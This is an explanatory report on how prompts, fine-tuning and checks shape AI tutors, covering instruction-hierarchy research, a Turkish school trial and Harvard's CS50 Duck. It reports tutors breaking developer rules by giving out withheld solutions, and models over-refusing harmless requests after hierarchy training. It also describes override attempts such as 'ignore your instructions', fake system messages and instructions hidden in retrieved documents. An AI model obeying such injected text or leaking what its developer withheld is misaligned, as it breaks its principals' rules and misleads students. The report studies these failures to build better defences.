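# Turning a general language model into a tutor: what fine-tuning and system prompts do and do not guarantee

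## What prompts and fine-tuning change in a language model

A language-model tutor is a general-purpose AI model set up to help students learn. Often the same model also drafts emails and writes software for other customers. Three parties shape what the tutor writes. A provider, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, trains the model. A developer, which may be a company, a university or a single teacher, turns it into a tutor. The student types messages, usually without seeing what the developer has added.

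Developers can write instructions that precede every conversation, supply examples and course material, train the model further, or add separate checks around it. These methods change different things. Keeping a tutor on the subject of algebra does not guarantee that it will refuse to solve a whole homework sheet, and a tutor that has stopped giving out answers may still teach algebra incorrectly.

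*LearnLM* (LearnLM Team, Google, 2024) reports that schools and education companies most often asked for a model that follows the developer's instructions, such as withholding the answer or staying on topic, even when a student tries to get around them. How well any method can ensure this depends on how a model produces text.

### How a model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces a marker that ends the reply. If $x$ is all the text before the reply and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the reply's tokens, the probability of the whole reply is

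$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Here $x$ includes the developer's instructions, any documents, the earlier conversation and the student's latest message. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay fixed while it replies. A developer can therefore change the probabilities only by changing $x$, through prompts, or the weights, through further training called fine-tuning. An external check changes neither; it inspects the model's input or output.

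OpenAI (2025) includes an example problem in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, about finding the dimensions of a rectangular garden that is 3 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 square metres. A general model that receives only this problem will almost certainly write $w(w+3)=40$ and solve it, giving a width of 5 metres and a length of 8. A model trained only to predict the next token might instead continue with a second exercise, as a textbook page would. The habit of answering comes from later training on conversations, in which the model learns to write the part of a helpful assistant. *LearnLM* describes current systems as "tuned to present information by default". A good tutor might reply with a question about how to write the area as an equation, but a model without instructions is unlikely to do so.

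Prompts and training can make a model likely to reply as a tutor should, but they do not rule out other replies, such as the full solution to a student's problem. In the standard design, the model's last step turns a raw score $z_j$ for each token into the probability $e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. An exponential is never zero, so the full solution keeps some probability, however small. Many applications discard the least likely tokens before drawing one, which does exclude some replies, but the cut-off depends on the probabilities at that moment, not on any rule about tutoring.

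### The system prompt and its four aims

The system prompt is text that the developer places before the conversation and that describes the model's role and rules. It makes some continuations more likely, and the provider's training strengthens this effect. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so if the developer deletes it, the tutor becomes a general assistant again.

Teaching staff use the University of Toronto's *AI Virtual Tutor* (2024) to build their own tutors. Its guide recommends writing a prompt in four parts: role, task, requirements and instructions. The guide's example is a biology tutor that teaches by asking questions. The prompt below adapts that example and adds lines on accuracy, scope and safety.

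| Line of the prompt | Aim |
|---|---|
| Act as a Socratic tutor for a first-year biology student. | Teaching behaviour |
| Take facts from the attached lecture notes, and tell the student when the notes do not cover a point. | Accuracy |
| Do not give the answer, even if the student asks for it. | Teaching behaviour |
| Ask one guiding question at a time, starting from what the student has written. | Teaching behaviour |
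| Discuss only cells and evolution, and steer other requests back to the course. | Scope |
| Refuse requests that could help someone cause harm, and point a student in distress to the university's support services. | Safety |

Accuracy means that what the tutor writes is true. Teaching behaviour is the kind of help it gives, and scope is the range of subjects it will discuss. Safety means that it refuses harmful requests and responds sensibly to a student at risk. A tutor can do well on any one of these and fail the others. For example, a tutor that never gives away answers can still tell a student that a wrong step is right.

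The lines also differ in how much they can add to the model. The teaching lines mostly select a way of replying that a general model is already capable of, such as asking guiding questions. The accuracy line cannot supply biology that the model lacks, and without the lecture notes it would do little more than encourage caution. The safety line largely repeats what the provider has already trained into the model. Toronto's own example consists almost entirely of teaching rules. It sets the subject only by naming the tutor's role, and it has no line on accuracy or harmful requests. It also includes an instruction never to reveal the prompt, which mainly protects the other rules.

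*LearnLM* also distinguishes hard constraints, such as not revealing the answer, from soft ones, such as using a motivating tone. Many teaching instructions are more nuanced than a word limit and harder for software to verify, and the Google team considers them harder for models to follow for the same reasons. Even the rule against revealing the answer can be ambiguous. If a tutor tells the student that the width is a whole number between 4 and 6, it has not written the answer, but only 5 fits.

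### Examples, solutions and course material

A developer can put an example of a good reply in the prompt instead of describing one. The University of Toronto guide suggests including a sample response to a student who asks what osmosis is, in which the tutor asks what the student already knows about how molecules move. Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, so one or two such dialogues can set the length, tone and timing of replies where a written rule leaves them open. These examples mainly affect how the tutor teaches, and a dialogue about osmosis does not make its explanation of meiosis more accurate.

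Worked solutions and course material in the input can make the model more accurate. If the input includes the solution to the garden problem, the model can compare a student's equation with a correct one instead of deriving one itself. For large courses, the developer can add a search step, called retrieval, that finds relevant passages and adds them to the input before the model replies. The improvement depends on the quality of the material, and the model can still misread the material or depart from it.

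Supplying a solution also puts the text that the tutor must withhold into the model's input. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI dataset called Tutor Jailbreak, in which the prompt contains the secret answer to a mathematics question and the user tries to extract it. A reply that gives only hints counts as a success. GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, succeeded in 96% of cases when the instruction came at the system level and 97% when it came from the developer. Further training raised both figures to 99%. Supplying the solution therefore improves the tutor's accuracy but leaves a small chance that the tutor will disclose it.

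### Fine-tuning and external checks

In supervised fine-tuning the developer collects example inputs $x_i$ with example replies $y_i$ and adjusts the weights, written $\theta$, so as to make those replies more probable. The quantity to minimise is minus the sum of the log-probabilities of the example replies:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,t-1}).$$

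Suppose an example reply begins with "What", as in "What have you tried so far?", and the model gives that token a probability of 2%. The token contributes $-\ln 0.02 \approx 3.9$ to the loss. If training raises the probability to 50%, the contribution falls to about 0.7. Probabilities sum to one, so other openings, including the one that begins a full solution, become less likely. Unlike the effect of a prompt, this change persists when the developer's instructions are absent.

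The fine-tuning objective has no separate term for truth or for following rules, so if an example reply contains an error, training makes that error more likely too. Training on a thousand dialogues with a patient tutor may teach the model to sound patient without improving its algebra. The objective also covers only the training examples, so the model's response to a message unlike any of them depends on how the training generalises, which the objective does not determine.

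The effect of fine-tuning depends heavily on the choice of examples, as *LearnLM* shows. The Google team began each training conversation with a system prompt describing the specific teaching behaviour it contained. Vague prompts did harm, because a model learns to ignore instructions that do not help it predict the reply. The team also mixed the tutoring data into Gemini's ordinary training, so that the model would learn to teach without losing its reasoning, factual accuracy or safety. It judged separate fine-tuning for every application impractical because of the cost, the upkeep and how quickly the underlying models improve, and it expected prompting to remain the best option for most developers.

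Preference training uses people's judgments of which replies are better to make the model more likely to produce the kind they favour. In reward training, the model writes replies, a scoring program or second model gives each one a number, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Deciding what a tutor's score should measure is a hard design problem in itself. Google's team first trained on supervised examples, then used a reward model built from raters' judgments of how well each reply followed its system prompt. Supervised training helped somewhat, and the second stage helped considerably more. The team attributed the larger gain to the subtle distinctions that raters make in long conversations.

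Unlike prompts and fine-tuning, external checks leave the tutoring model's probabilities unchanged. A filter can stop a student's message before the model receives it, or a second model can read a draft reply and block it. These checks can catch failures that training did not remove, but a check that is itself a language model will sometimes make errors too.

### Whose instructions come first

A student's message can contradict the developer's instructions, as when the student writes "ignore your instructions and solve it". Providers train their models to resolve such conflicts by putting the provider's rules first, then the developer's, then the user's.

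Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI named this ranking in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They argued that many attacks on chatbots succeeded because models often gave a system prompt the same priority as text from strangers, like an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. To address this, they created two kinds of training data. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different levels of the ranking and trained the model to satisfy all of them. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to respond as though the lower-ranked one were absent. The training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to attacks by as much as 63% and worked much better than describing the ranking in the system prompt. However, the retrained model refused harmless requests more often on two test sets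 designed to provoke such refusals, and the researchers expected it to remain vulnerable to strong attacks.

OpenAI has since made the scheme more detailed. In the October 2025 Model Spec, fixed "root" rules come first, followed by system messages from OpenAI, developer messages and user messages. A tutor's system prompt, as the term is usually used, counts as a developer message. Default guidelines, which context can override, rank below user messages, and text from tools or quoted documents has no authority. In the document's version of the garden problem, the developer has asked for hints only, and the student demands a full solution and tells the model to disregard its instructions. In the approved reply, the model offers to work through the problem together and asks how to turn the description into an equation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a revision in August 2026, but the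 main changes listed concern teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own abilities.

Guo and colleagues write the rule down exactly. Start with the set $R_0$ of all possible replies and go down the ranking from the top. Let $A_i$ be the set of replies that would satisfy the party at rank $i$. As long as at least one remaining reply is also in $A_i$, the model keeps only the replies that are in both sets:

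$$R_i = R_{i-1} \cap A_i.$$

If no remaining reply is in $A_i$, the model disregards that party's instruction, and $R_i = R_{i-1}$.

If the developer allows only hints and the student asks for Spanish, the tutor should do both by giving hints in Spanish. If the student instead asks for the full solution, no reply can satisfy both, and the tutor should follow the developer's rule.

Other providers rank instructions too. *LearnLM* describes the same precedence of developer over user in Google's Gemini. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which guides the training of Anthropic's Claude models, distinguishes Anthropic, "operators" (developers) and users in a "principal hierarchy". However, Anthropic generally prefers trained judgment to strict rules, though it keeps a small number of absolute prohibitions.

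No provider's model runs the formula above as a program. In an operating system, code separate from the user's request checks whether the user has permission to open a file, and the wording of the request can't change that check. A language model instead processes the developer's rules and the student's message as parts of one sequence, using the same weights for both. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes how, as a result, the user's request can receive too much weight inside the model and override the privileged instruction.

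One part of the arrangement does resemble access control, because the application attaches the label that marks a message as coming from the developer or the user, and a student cannot change it. But a student can type text that imitates a message from the developer, and Guo and colleagues include fake system messages among their test attacks. The model defers to the real label only because it has learned to do so.

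*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a study for the security firm HiddenLayer, tested how well 32 model configurations keep to the ranking. When a user's request conflicted with a rule in the system prompt, the models kept the rule 84.6% of the time on average. They succeeded on 96.6% of comparable tasks without a conflict, so most of the shortfall comes from the conflict itself. Results varied widely between models. GPT 5.4 kept 98.3% of the rules, while Qwen 3 235B, an open-weight model, kept 60.4%.

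How often a rule held also depended on its type. Limits on topic and stance held in 93.8% of cases, which is encouraging for keeping a tutor on its subject. Restrictions on disclosing information, the category closest to withholding a solution, held in 82.0%.

The wording of a rule made a large difference. On a matched set of direct requests to break a rule, models followed it 78.3% of the time when the prompt stated it plainly, and 93.2% when the prompt also told them to ignore attempts to override it. This fits the University of Toronto guide's advice to reinforce the most important rules, though the guide recommends repetition and the benchmark tested firmer wording. Adding a scripted refusal lowered the score to 85.0%, but models then also had to give the exact refusal to pass, so they may not have broken the original rule more often.

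Models are more vulnerable to instructions in retrieved material. When McCauley and colleagues hid a conflicting instruction in a document or other tool output, models resisted it 69.6% of the time on average. When the hidden text asked for a false account of the document's contents, they resisted only 45.4% of the time. A tutor that reads web pages or uploaded worksheets is exposed to such instructions, which can make it misreport what those materials say.

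Newer models score higher on their makers' own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 99.99% on the company's evaluations of users trying to override higher-ranked instructions. Following that ranking is only one part of intended behaviour. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI models against the whole Model Spec with 596 mostly everyday prompts. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied on 87% of them and the older GPT-4o on 72%. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute figures too seriously because the prompts are not weighted by importance or frequency. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a target for behaviour and says that "training can never fully cover the space of all possible behaviors".

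### Tendency and guarantee

These percentages describe tendencies, or how often a model kept a rule on a particular set of inputs. A guarantee is a limit that holds for every input, within stated assumptions. For example, if a tutoring website's server accepts at most fifty messages a day from each account, that limit holds whatever the student types, provided the server works correctly. Some researchers have also sought provable limits on a model's subject matter, but system prompts and ordinary fine-tuning don't provide them.

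A tutor that follows a rule in almost every reply can still break it often over many replies. Suppose a tutor breaks its no-answers rule in 1% of replies, independently of its other replies. The probability that it keeps the rule through a 20-reply conversation is $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$, so the chance of at least one break is about 18%. In a class of thirty students with 20 replies each, the expected number of breaks is six, and the chance of none is about 0.2%.

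Replies in one conversation are not independent. Once a solution has appeared, it stays in the input for later replies, and a student who has found a phrasing that gets the tutor to give a solution can use it again. If failures cluster in this way, fewer conversations contain a failure at the same overall failure rate, but those that do contain more of them.

A model that rarely fails on a single attempt can still have a substantial chance of failing against a persistent attacker. Guo and colleagues paid people to attack GPT-5-Mini on simple rule-keeping tasks, such as guarding a password, and to refine their attacks as they went. Single attempts succeeded 1.5% of the time, and attackers made about 33 attempts per task. If the attempts were independent, attackers would have succeeded on roughly 39% of tasks; they succeeded on 36%. After further training, the success rate per attempt fell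 to 0.4%. With about 52 attempts per task, the same calculation gives around 19%, and attackers succeeded on 12%. The calculation uses averages and rounded rates, so the gap between 19% and 12% may not mean much. Adding a second model to monitor the replies lowered the success rate per task to 7%.

The other calculation concerns what a clean test can show. A developer tries $n$ independent messages and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a result is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that the test fails to exclude at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

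$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A model that passes 300 tests without a failure could still fail in about 1% of its replies. If failures are independent, that rate gives an 18% chance of at least one failure in a 20-reply conversation. To be confident that this chance is below 1%, the developer would need about 6,000 consecutive clean replies, far more than most teachers will test before term.

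Both calculations also assume that the test messages resemble the ones students will send. Testing 6,000 polite questions gives no bound on the failure rate for students who claim to be the teacher, paste in a fake system message or ask for the answer one digit at a time. OpenAI gives a similar caution about the alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra, saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

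## A school trial in Turkey: one model, two tutoring prompts

In autumn 2023, a large high school in Turkey tried out two mathematics tutors on its students. Both used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with the same chat interface, and they differed only in their system prompts. One prompt asked the model to help with a problem. The other also included the solution and told the model to give hints instead of answers. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, reports the effect on students' marks.

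The trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes across grades 9 to 11. Their four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a familiar topic at the board, students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books, notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, so the exam tested what students had learned from the practice. Practice marks also counted towards final grades, so students had a reason to get correct answers by any means.

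The researchers assigned whole classes at random to one of three groups for the practice period. The control group had textbooks and notes but no AI. The other two groups also had laptops that opened only the tutoring site, which ran "GPT Base" for one group and "GPT Tutor" for the other.

### The two prompts

GPT Base's prompt was a few lines long. It gave the model the goal of tutoring a student through the problem, quoted the problem and asked the model to follow the student's instructions carefully. It did not forbid giving the answer, and a student who typed "what is the answer?" typically got an answer.

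GPT Tutor's prompt added material that teachers had written for each problem. In one problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to $2x-3y+5=0$. The prompt gave the answer, $2x-3y+13=0$, and four steps that lead to it. It also suggested an opening question about the slopes of parallel lines and explained how to respond to a likely mistake, reading the slope as 2 instead of 2/3. This material helped accuracy because GPT-4 did not have to solve the problem itself.

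The prompt also set rules for the model's behaviour, though these did nothing to make its hints correct. The model had to ask for the student's work before helping, reveal as little as possible at first, and never give the full solution. It had to ignore requests to role-play or override its instructions, and discuss only the problem. If a student offered an answer, it had to say whether the answer was right.

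Hand-written prompts can contain mistakes. The example the researchers printed introduces a lesson on conditional propositions, a topic in logic, but then gives the problem about parallel lines.

### Practice marks and exam marks

Independent graders marked the work on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the control group's average score and each tutor group's difference from it, adjusted for students' earlier grades and for differences between sessions, teachers and graders.

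| Group | Practice, with the tutor | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (average) | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base (difference) | +0.137, or 48% | −0.054, or 17% |
| GPT Tutor (difference) | +0.361, or 127% | −0.004, not distinguishable from zero |

The percentages are large partly because the control group's marks were low. The estimate of GPT Base's harm also depends somewhat on the method. In the simpler comparisons that the researchers registered in advance, students with GPT Base scored 0.035 below the control group on the exam, a loss of about 11%. The loss is unlikely to be due to chance under either method.

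The trial rules out a large benefit from GPT Tutor but not a small one, so it does not establish that the tutor had no effect. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.03 to a gain of about 0.02. Education researchers usually express such effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores spread. A gain of 0.2 SD would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. On that scale, the trial's range is roughly a loss of 0.11 SD to a gain of 0.08 SD.

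*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) says the lack of a detected deficit with GPT Tutor suggests, but does not prove, that a tutor's design can reduce the harm. That caution makes sense for the comparison with the control group, because failing to detect a loss is weak evidence that there was none. But the researchers also compared the two tutors directly, and students with GPT Tutor scored 0.028 higher on the exam than those with GPT Base, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The evidence that GPT Tutor's prompt was better than GPT Base's is therefore stronger than the evidence that it was harmless.

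Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor believed they had done better on the exam than they had. A school that relied on a satisfaction survey would have missed the harm from GPT Base and credited GPT Tutor with a benefit that did not appear in the exam results.

### Errors or copying

GPT Base could have harmed learning by teaching students wrong methods, or by letting them copy its answers instead of working through the practice problems themselves.

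The researchers measured GPT Base's errors by sending it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly 51% of the time. It made a logical error, meaning it used a wrong method, in 42% of answers, and it used the right method but made an arithmetic error in 8% (figures are rounded). Error rates varied a great deal between problems, so the researchers could test whether wrong methods misled students. If they did, students with GPT Base should have done worst on exam problems whose practice counterparts the model tended to get wrong.

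In simplified form, the regression behind this test is

$$\text{mark} = \beta B + \gamma_L (B \times L) + \gamma_A (B \times A) + \text{other terms},$$

where $B$ is 1 for students with GPT Base and 0 for the rest, and $L$ and $A$ are the shares of logical and arithmetic errors on the practice problem. The other terms include matching ones for GPT Tutor, the error rates themselves (harder problems produce more errors) and the earlier adjustments. The interaction $\gamma_L$ measures how much the effect of GPT Base changes as logical errors become more common.

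For practice marks, $\beta$ was 0.362 and $\gamma_L$ was −0.448. GPT Base therefore raised marks by 0.362 on a problem that GPT-4 always solved. On a problem where GPT-4 always used a wrong method, the estimated effect was $0.362-0.448=-0.086$, which means lower marks than in the control group. For exam marks, $\gamma_L$ was −0.029 with a standard error of 0.040, so the researchers found no evidence that wrong methods carried over to the exam.

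The researchers took the effect of the model's arithmetic errors as another sign that students were copying. High-school students know arithmetic fairly well and should catch these errors if they read a solution carefully. Yet arithmetic errors lowered practice marks about as much as logical errors did ($\gamma_A$ was −0.492).

The chat logs also fit this account. In the last session, students asked for the answer in 36% of opening messages to GPT Base and pasted in the question in another 26%. They offered an attempted answer in 24% of opening messages to GPT Tutor, asked for help working the problem out in 22% and pasted in the question in 13%. Students also sent GPT Tutor more messages and spent 13% more time with it.

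Bastani and colleagues conclude that copying was the main cause. That is the more likely explanation, but the regression supports it less firmly than the logs do. Putting the average error rates into the exam estimates gives

$$-0.035 - 0.029 \times 0.42 - 0.099 \times 0.08 \approx -0.055,$$

which is almost exactly the overall loss. About two thirds of it (the −0.035) would remain if GPT Base never made an error. But that figure has a standard error of 0.027, so it could be zero. And the margin of error on $\gamma_L$ stretches to about −0.107, at which point logical errors alone would account for 0.045 of the loss, or most of it.

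GPT Tutor's prompt contained the correct solution, so GPT Base's errors could not have misled its students. Yet the corresponding interaction on the exam was −0.086, larger than the one for GPT Base. Either these estimates are very noisy or they reflect something about the problems besides misleading answers.

If copying caused most of the harm, a more accurate GPT Base would not have prevented it, because better answers would have made copying more rewarding.

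### Two changes made at once

The trial measures the effect of the GPT Tutor prompt as a whole. To separate the effects of the solutions and the hints-only rule, the researchers would have needed two more groups, one whose tutor had the solutions but not the rule, and one whose tutor had the rule but not the solutions. GPT Base was also told to follow the student's wishes, an instruction missing from the printed GPT Tutor prompt.

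The trial had no group whose tutor had the solutions but no hints-only rule, but the regression gives a rough idea of how such a group might have done. On problems that GPT-4 always solved, GPT Base students effectively had a tutor with the correct answer and no rule against giving it to them. Their estimated practice gain on those problems was 0.362, about the same as GPT Tutor's 0.337. This suggests that accuracy explains most of the gap in practice marks between the two tutors, and Bastani and colleagues likewise attribute that gap to the teachers' material. The exam estimate for the same problems was still negative, though imprecise, so the hints-only rule may be what protected GPT Tutor students on the exam. But the trial did not randomize error rates across problems, and the problems GPT-4 could solve may differ from the others in ways that also affect learning.

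The trial did not test a tutor that had the hints-only rule but no solutions. In 2023 such a tutor would have judged students' steps using a model that got about half of these problems wrong, so its hints might well have been poor. The hints-only rule may have worked as well as it did only because the teachers had supplied the solutions.

The supplied solutions also covered only the problems that teachers had prepared. A co-author who had headed the school's mathematics department led the preparation, with help from another teacher whom the project employed part-time. If a student had asked about a homework question outside that set, GPT-4 would have had to rely on its own mathematics. The rule against discussing anything else partly hid this limit by keeping conversations on the prepared problems. Neither that rule nor the one against giving away the solution was guaranteed to hold, and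 the researchers say only that GPT-4 "typically" withheld the solution.

### Accuracy since GPT-4

GPT-4's 51% was low even by the standards of its time. *Beyond Final Answers* (2025) reports that, with advanced prompting, GPT-4 scored over 90% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and about 80% on the harder MATH set. The Turkish test used a prompt that only asked for the answer, and some of its problems came from university entrance exams. Models have become far better at mathematics, and a leading model of 2026 should get nearly all of the 57 problems right.

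Researchers now trust models with more of the tutoring. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash tutor adults in writing equations, with no human reviewing its messages. They still put the correct equation and a prepared explanation in its prompt. This takes little effort for a single known problem and removes one source of error.

More accurate models do not necessarily produce more learning. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used different model versions, even though GPT-4 is better at reasoning than GPT-3.5. This is weak evidence because the studies differ in many other ways. The result is consistent with the Turkish trial, where practice marks depended heavily on the model's accuracy but exam marks did not clearly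 depend on it.

### Later trials of tutors that withhold answers

Whether a hints-only tutor helps depends on the alternative, and the evidence is fairly favourable when the alternative is a chatbot that answers freely. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) identified six experiments, including the Turkish one, that steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI tool. In four, steering students to do more of the work themselves raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. The Turkish figure, for GPT Tutor against GPT Base, was 0.18 SD. In one of the two exceptions, students with a scaffolded tutor learned about as much as students with ordinary ChatGPT.

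Their own experiment shows that unrestricted AI does not always harm learning. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with ChatGPT and some without. On an unaided test straight afterwards, students with access to AI scored 0.28 SD higher. A week later the estimate was 0.21 SD, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most students who used AI had it explain things. The few who only had it write for them had lost their advantage in essay quality a week later. The students in Turkey, by contrast, needed correct answers to a set of problems and could raise their marks with less effort by copying.

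A stricter test is whether students learn more with a hints-only tutor than with no AI. Jill Barshay reported in The Hechinger Report in July 2026 that they had not consistently done so.

The longest trial so far tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education charity Khan Academy, which withholds answers and asks guiding questions. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) covers two years of its use in remedial mathematics sessions at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students assigned to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about what earlier estimates would predict for the same practice on Khan Academy without AI. Because the control classes did not use Khan Academy, the trial cannot separate the tutor's effect from the platform's, but the chat records suggest that the tutor added little. The median student messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise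 sessions in which they made a mistake, and 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) made the cleaner comparison. More than 6,000 middle-school students used the same practice platform, either with an AI tutor designed to avoid direct answers or without AI. The version without AI showed a worked solution after each mistake. Some students also had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. A week later, AI made almost no difference for students without that requirement. Among students who had it, the AI group scored about three percentage points higher on one type of practised question, a result of borderline statistical significance.

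They also suggest that GPT Tutor produced no gain in Turkey because students may have lost interest once they realised it would not give answers. The Turkish logs don't support this very well. Students sent GPT Tutor more messages per problem than other students sent GPT Base, and the number grew over the four sessions. The GPT Tutor students may have been busy without learning much, or the control group may have learned just as much from the same problems with a textbook.

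Asher and colleagues found a clearer gain with a tutor that responded after every attempt. They had 400 adults practise turning word problems about fences into equations. One group discussed each mistake with the tutor, while others saw the correct equation, with or without an explanation. The tutor was supposed to withhold the equation at first but give it if the learner had not reached it after six replies, a less strict rule than GPT Tutor's. Learners corrected 64% of their errors in these conversations. On harder versions of the practised problems, they scored 0.24 SD above the groups that read explanations. The researchers had not predicted this gain, which only just reached statistical significance and did not extend to other kinds of problem. The tutor group's sessions also lasted nearly twice as long.

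Most of the remaining evidence is less direct:

- *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that over 95% of a general assistant's replies explained or solved the problem when it had no teaching prompt. How much scaffolding students received did not consistently predict their exam scores.
- *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) tested a tutor for mathematical proofs that is also called GPTutor but is a different system. Homework marks rose and exam marks did not.
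- In *Beyond Access* (2026), statistics students who used AI with guidance had higher average exam marks than the rest, but the difference was not significant. The groups reflected how students had behaved, so they may have differed from the start.
- *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI tutors built from two prompts matched human tutors in preparing students for the GRE, a graduate admissions test. It counted differences of up to 0.25 SD as equivalent, which is slightly more than the whole gain that Asher and colleagues measured.
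- Students in UK schools did at least as well with a fine-tuned model as with human tutors, according to the LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, though human tutors checked every message.

Some of the Turkish trial's researchers, who had criticized unguarded chatbots, have since studied how to choose practice problems. Barshay describes a University of Pennsylvania experiment with nearly 800 high-school students in Taiwan who were learning to program in Python. They all used the same AI tutor, which gave hints but withheld answers. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems, while an algorithm chose each problem for the other half based on the student's progress. The students with algorithm-chosen problems did better on the final exam, and since both groups had the same tutor, the gain came from the choice of problems.

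## Harvard's CS50 Duck: a no-solutions rule over ten million messages

The researchers in Turkey reported only that GPT Tutor "typically" withheld the solution. The staff of CS50, Harvard's introductory computer science course, have published something closer to a failure rate. In 2023 they launched a chatbot instructed not to do students' homework, and later searched about 10 million of its replies for code.

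The CS50 Duck is named after programmers' habit of explaining faulty code aloud to a rubber duck to find the mistake. The course bans ChatGPT and similar tools for coursework but allows the Duck, which serves a huge online audience as well as several hundred students on campus. By mid-November 2024, about 211,000 students had used it, at an average cost of $1.50 per student per year, according to *Improving AI in CS50* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025).

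### A general model and a long prompt

*Teaching CS50 with AI* (Liu, Zenke and colleagues, 2024) describes the original system. A student's message goes first to the course's server, which removes personal details, places the message in a template and adds a system prompt before it. The server then sends the whole conversation to an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud, at first GPT-4 and later GPT-4o. The course staff had not trained either model, so whatever made the Duck a tutor was in the text sent to the model or in the server's code.

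The system prompt was nearly 1,000 tokens long, or roughly 750 words. CS50 (2025) included an excerpt in its slides for a teachers' workshop. The excerpt tells the model to act as a friendly teaching assistant that is also a rubber duck, to answer only questions about CS50 and computer science, and not to "provide full answers to problem sets", the course's homework. An April Fools version said the duck was in the singer Rick Astley's band and told it to work "Never Gonna Give You Up" into its replies.

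To make the Duck more accurate, the staff split the lecture captions into 30-second segments and converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a student asks "What is Flask?", the server converts the question too and finds the segments with the most similar embeddings. It then adds their text to the prompt, in this case a passage that introduces Flask as a library for building web applications. In the original system, only questions on the course's discussion forum triggered this search. Retrieval makes the model less likely to explain Flask incorrectly, but it doesn't stop the model from writing a student's homework.

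The server also limits how many messages a student can send. In the original design, each student had ten "hearts", every message used one up, and one came back every three minutes. This limit held whatever the student typed, but it guaranteed only a cap on the number of messages. David Malan, the professor who runs the course, recalled in an interview, *Taming the Duck, for starters* (Larkin, 2026), that some students had asked the Duck something like 200 questions, which would take at least nine and a half hours under the original settings.

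A second piece of code checks for unusual strings of symbols, which can mean that a student is trying to override the prompt. If it finds any, it sends the message to GPT-4 in a separate request and ends the session if GPT-4 classifies the message as an attack. A student who asks for the solution in plain English would not trigger this check.

### Code in a fifth of replies

The 2025 audit looked for code blocks, the boxes in which chat programs display code. Software can find them easily because the model marks where each one begins and usually names the programming language.

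| Model | Replies | Replies with a code block | Conversations with a code block |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6,487,201 | 20% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 3,203,702 | 25% | 56% |
| Both | about 9.7 million | 22% | 48% |

The code was concentrated in some conversations. The roughly 1.3 million conversations averaged about seven replies each. If every reply had an independent 22% chance of containing code, more than 80% of seven-reply conversations would include some. Only 48% of all conversations did, and those averaged more than three replies with code. Uneven lengths explain part of the gap, since short conversations offer few chances for code. Some students also probably kept asking for code.

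A code block is only a rough sign that the Duck broke its rule. It might contain the student's own faulty line, or a three-line loop for someone who asked what a loop is. The published rule forbids full answers to homework, so it allows both. A reply can also give away a whole solution without a code block, by describing every step in English.

If $q$ is the share of replies with code that give away a solution, and $m$ is the same share among replies without code, the overall rate is

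$$0.22\,q + 0.78\,m.$$

The Duck would give away a solution in about 2% of replies if $q = 5\%$ and $m = 1\%$, and in about 15% if $q = 50\%$ and $m = 5\%$. Liu and colleagues did not publish either share, though staff could have estimated both by grading a few hundred replies of each kind.

They did find signs that neither share was negligible. Phrases like "here's an example" appeared 1.9 million times, and "here's a basic example" often introduced a full answer to the student's question. Other examples needed only minor changes to become a complete solution. When the Duck offered just a hint, it often went on to list the next steps in detail.

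### Instruction dilution

Liu and colleagues attribute much of this to "instruction dilution", their term for a model's failure to follow some instructions because the system prompt is too long and detailed. On this account, the rule against solutions has less influence when the prompt contains many other instructions.

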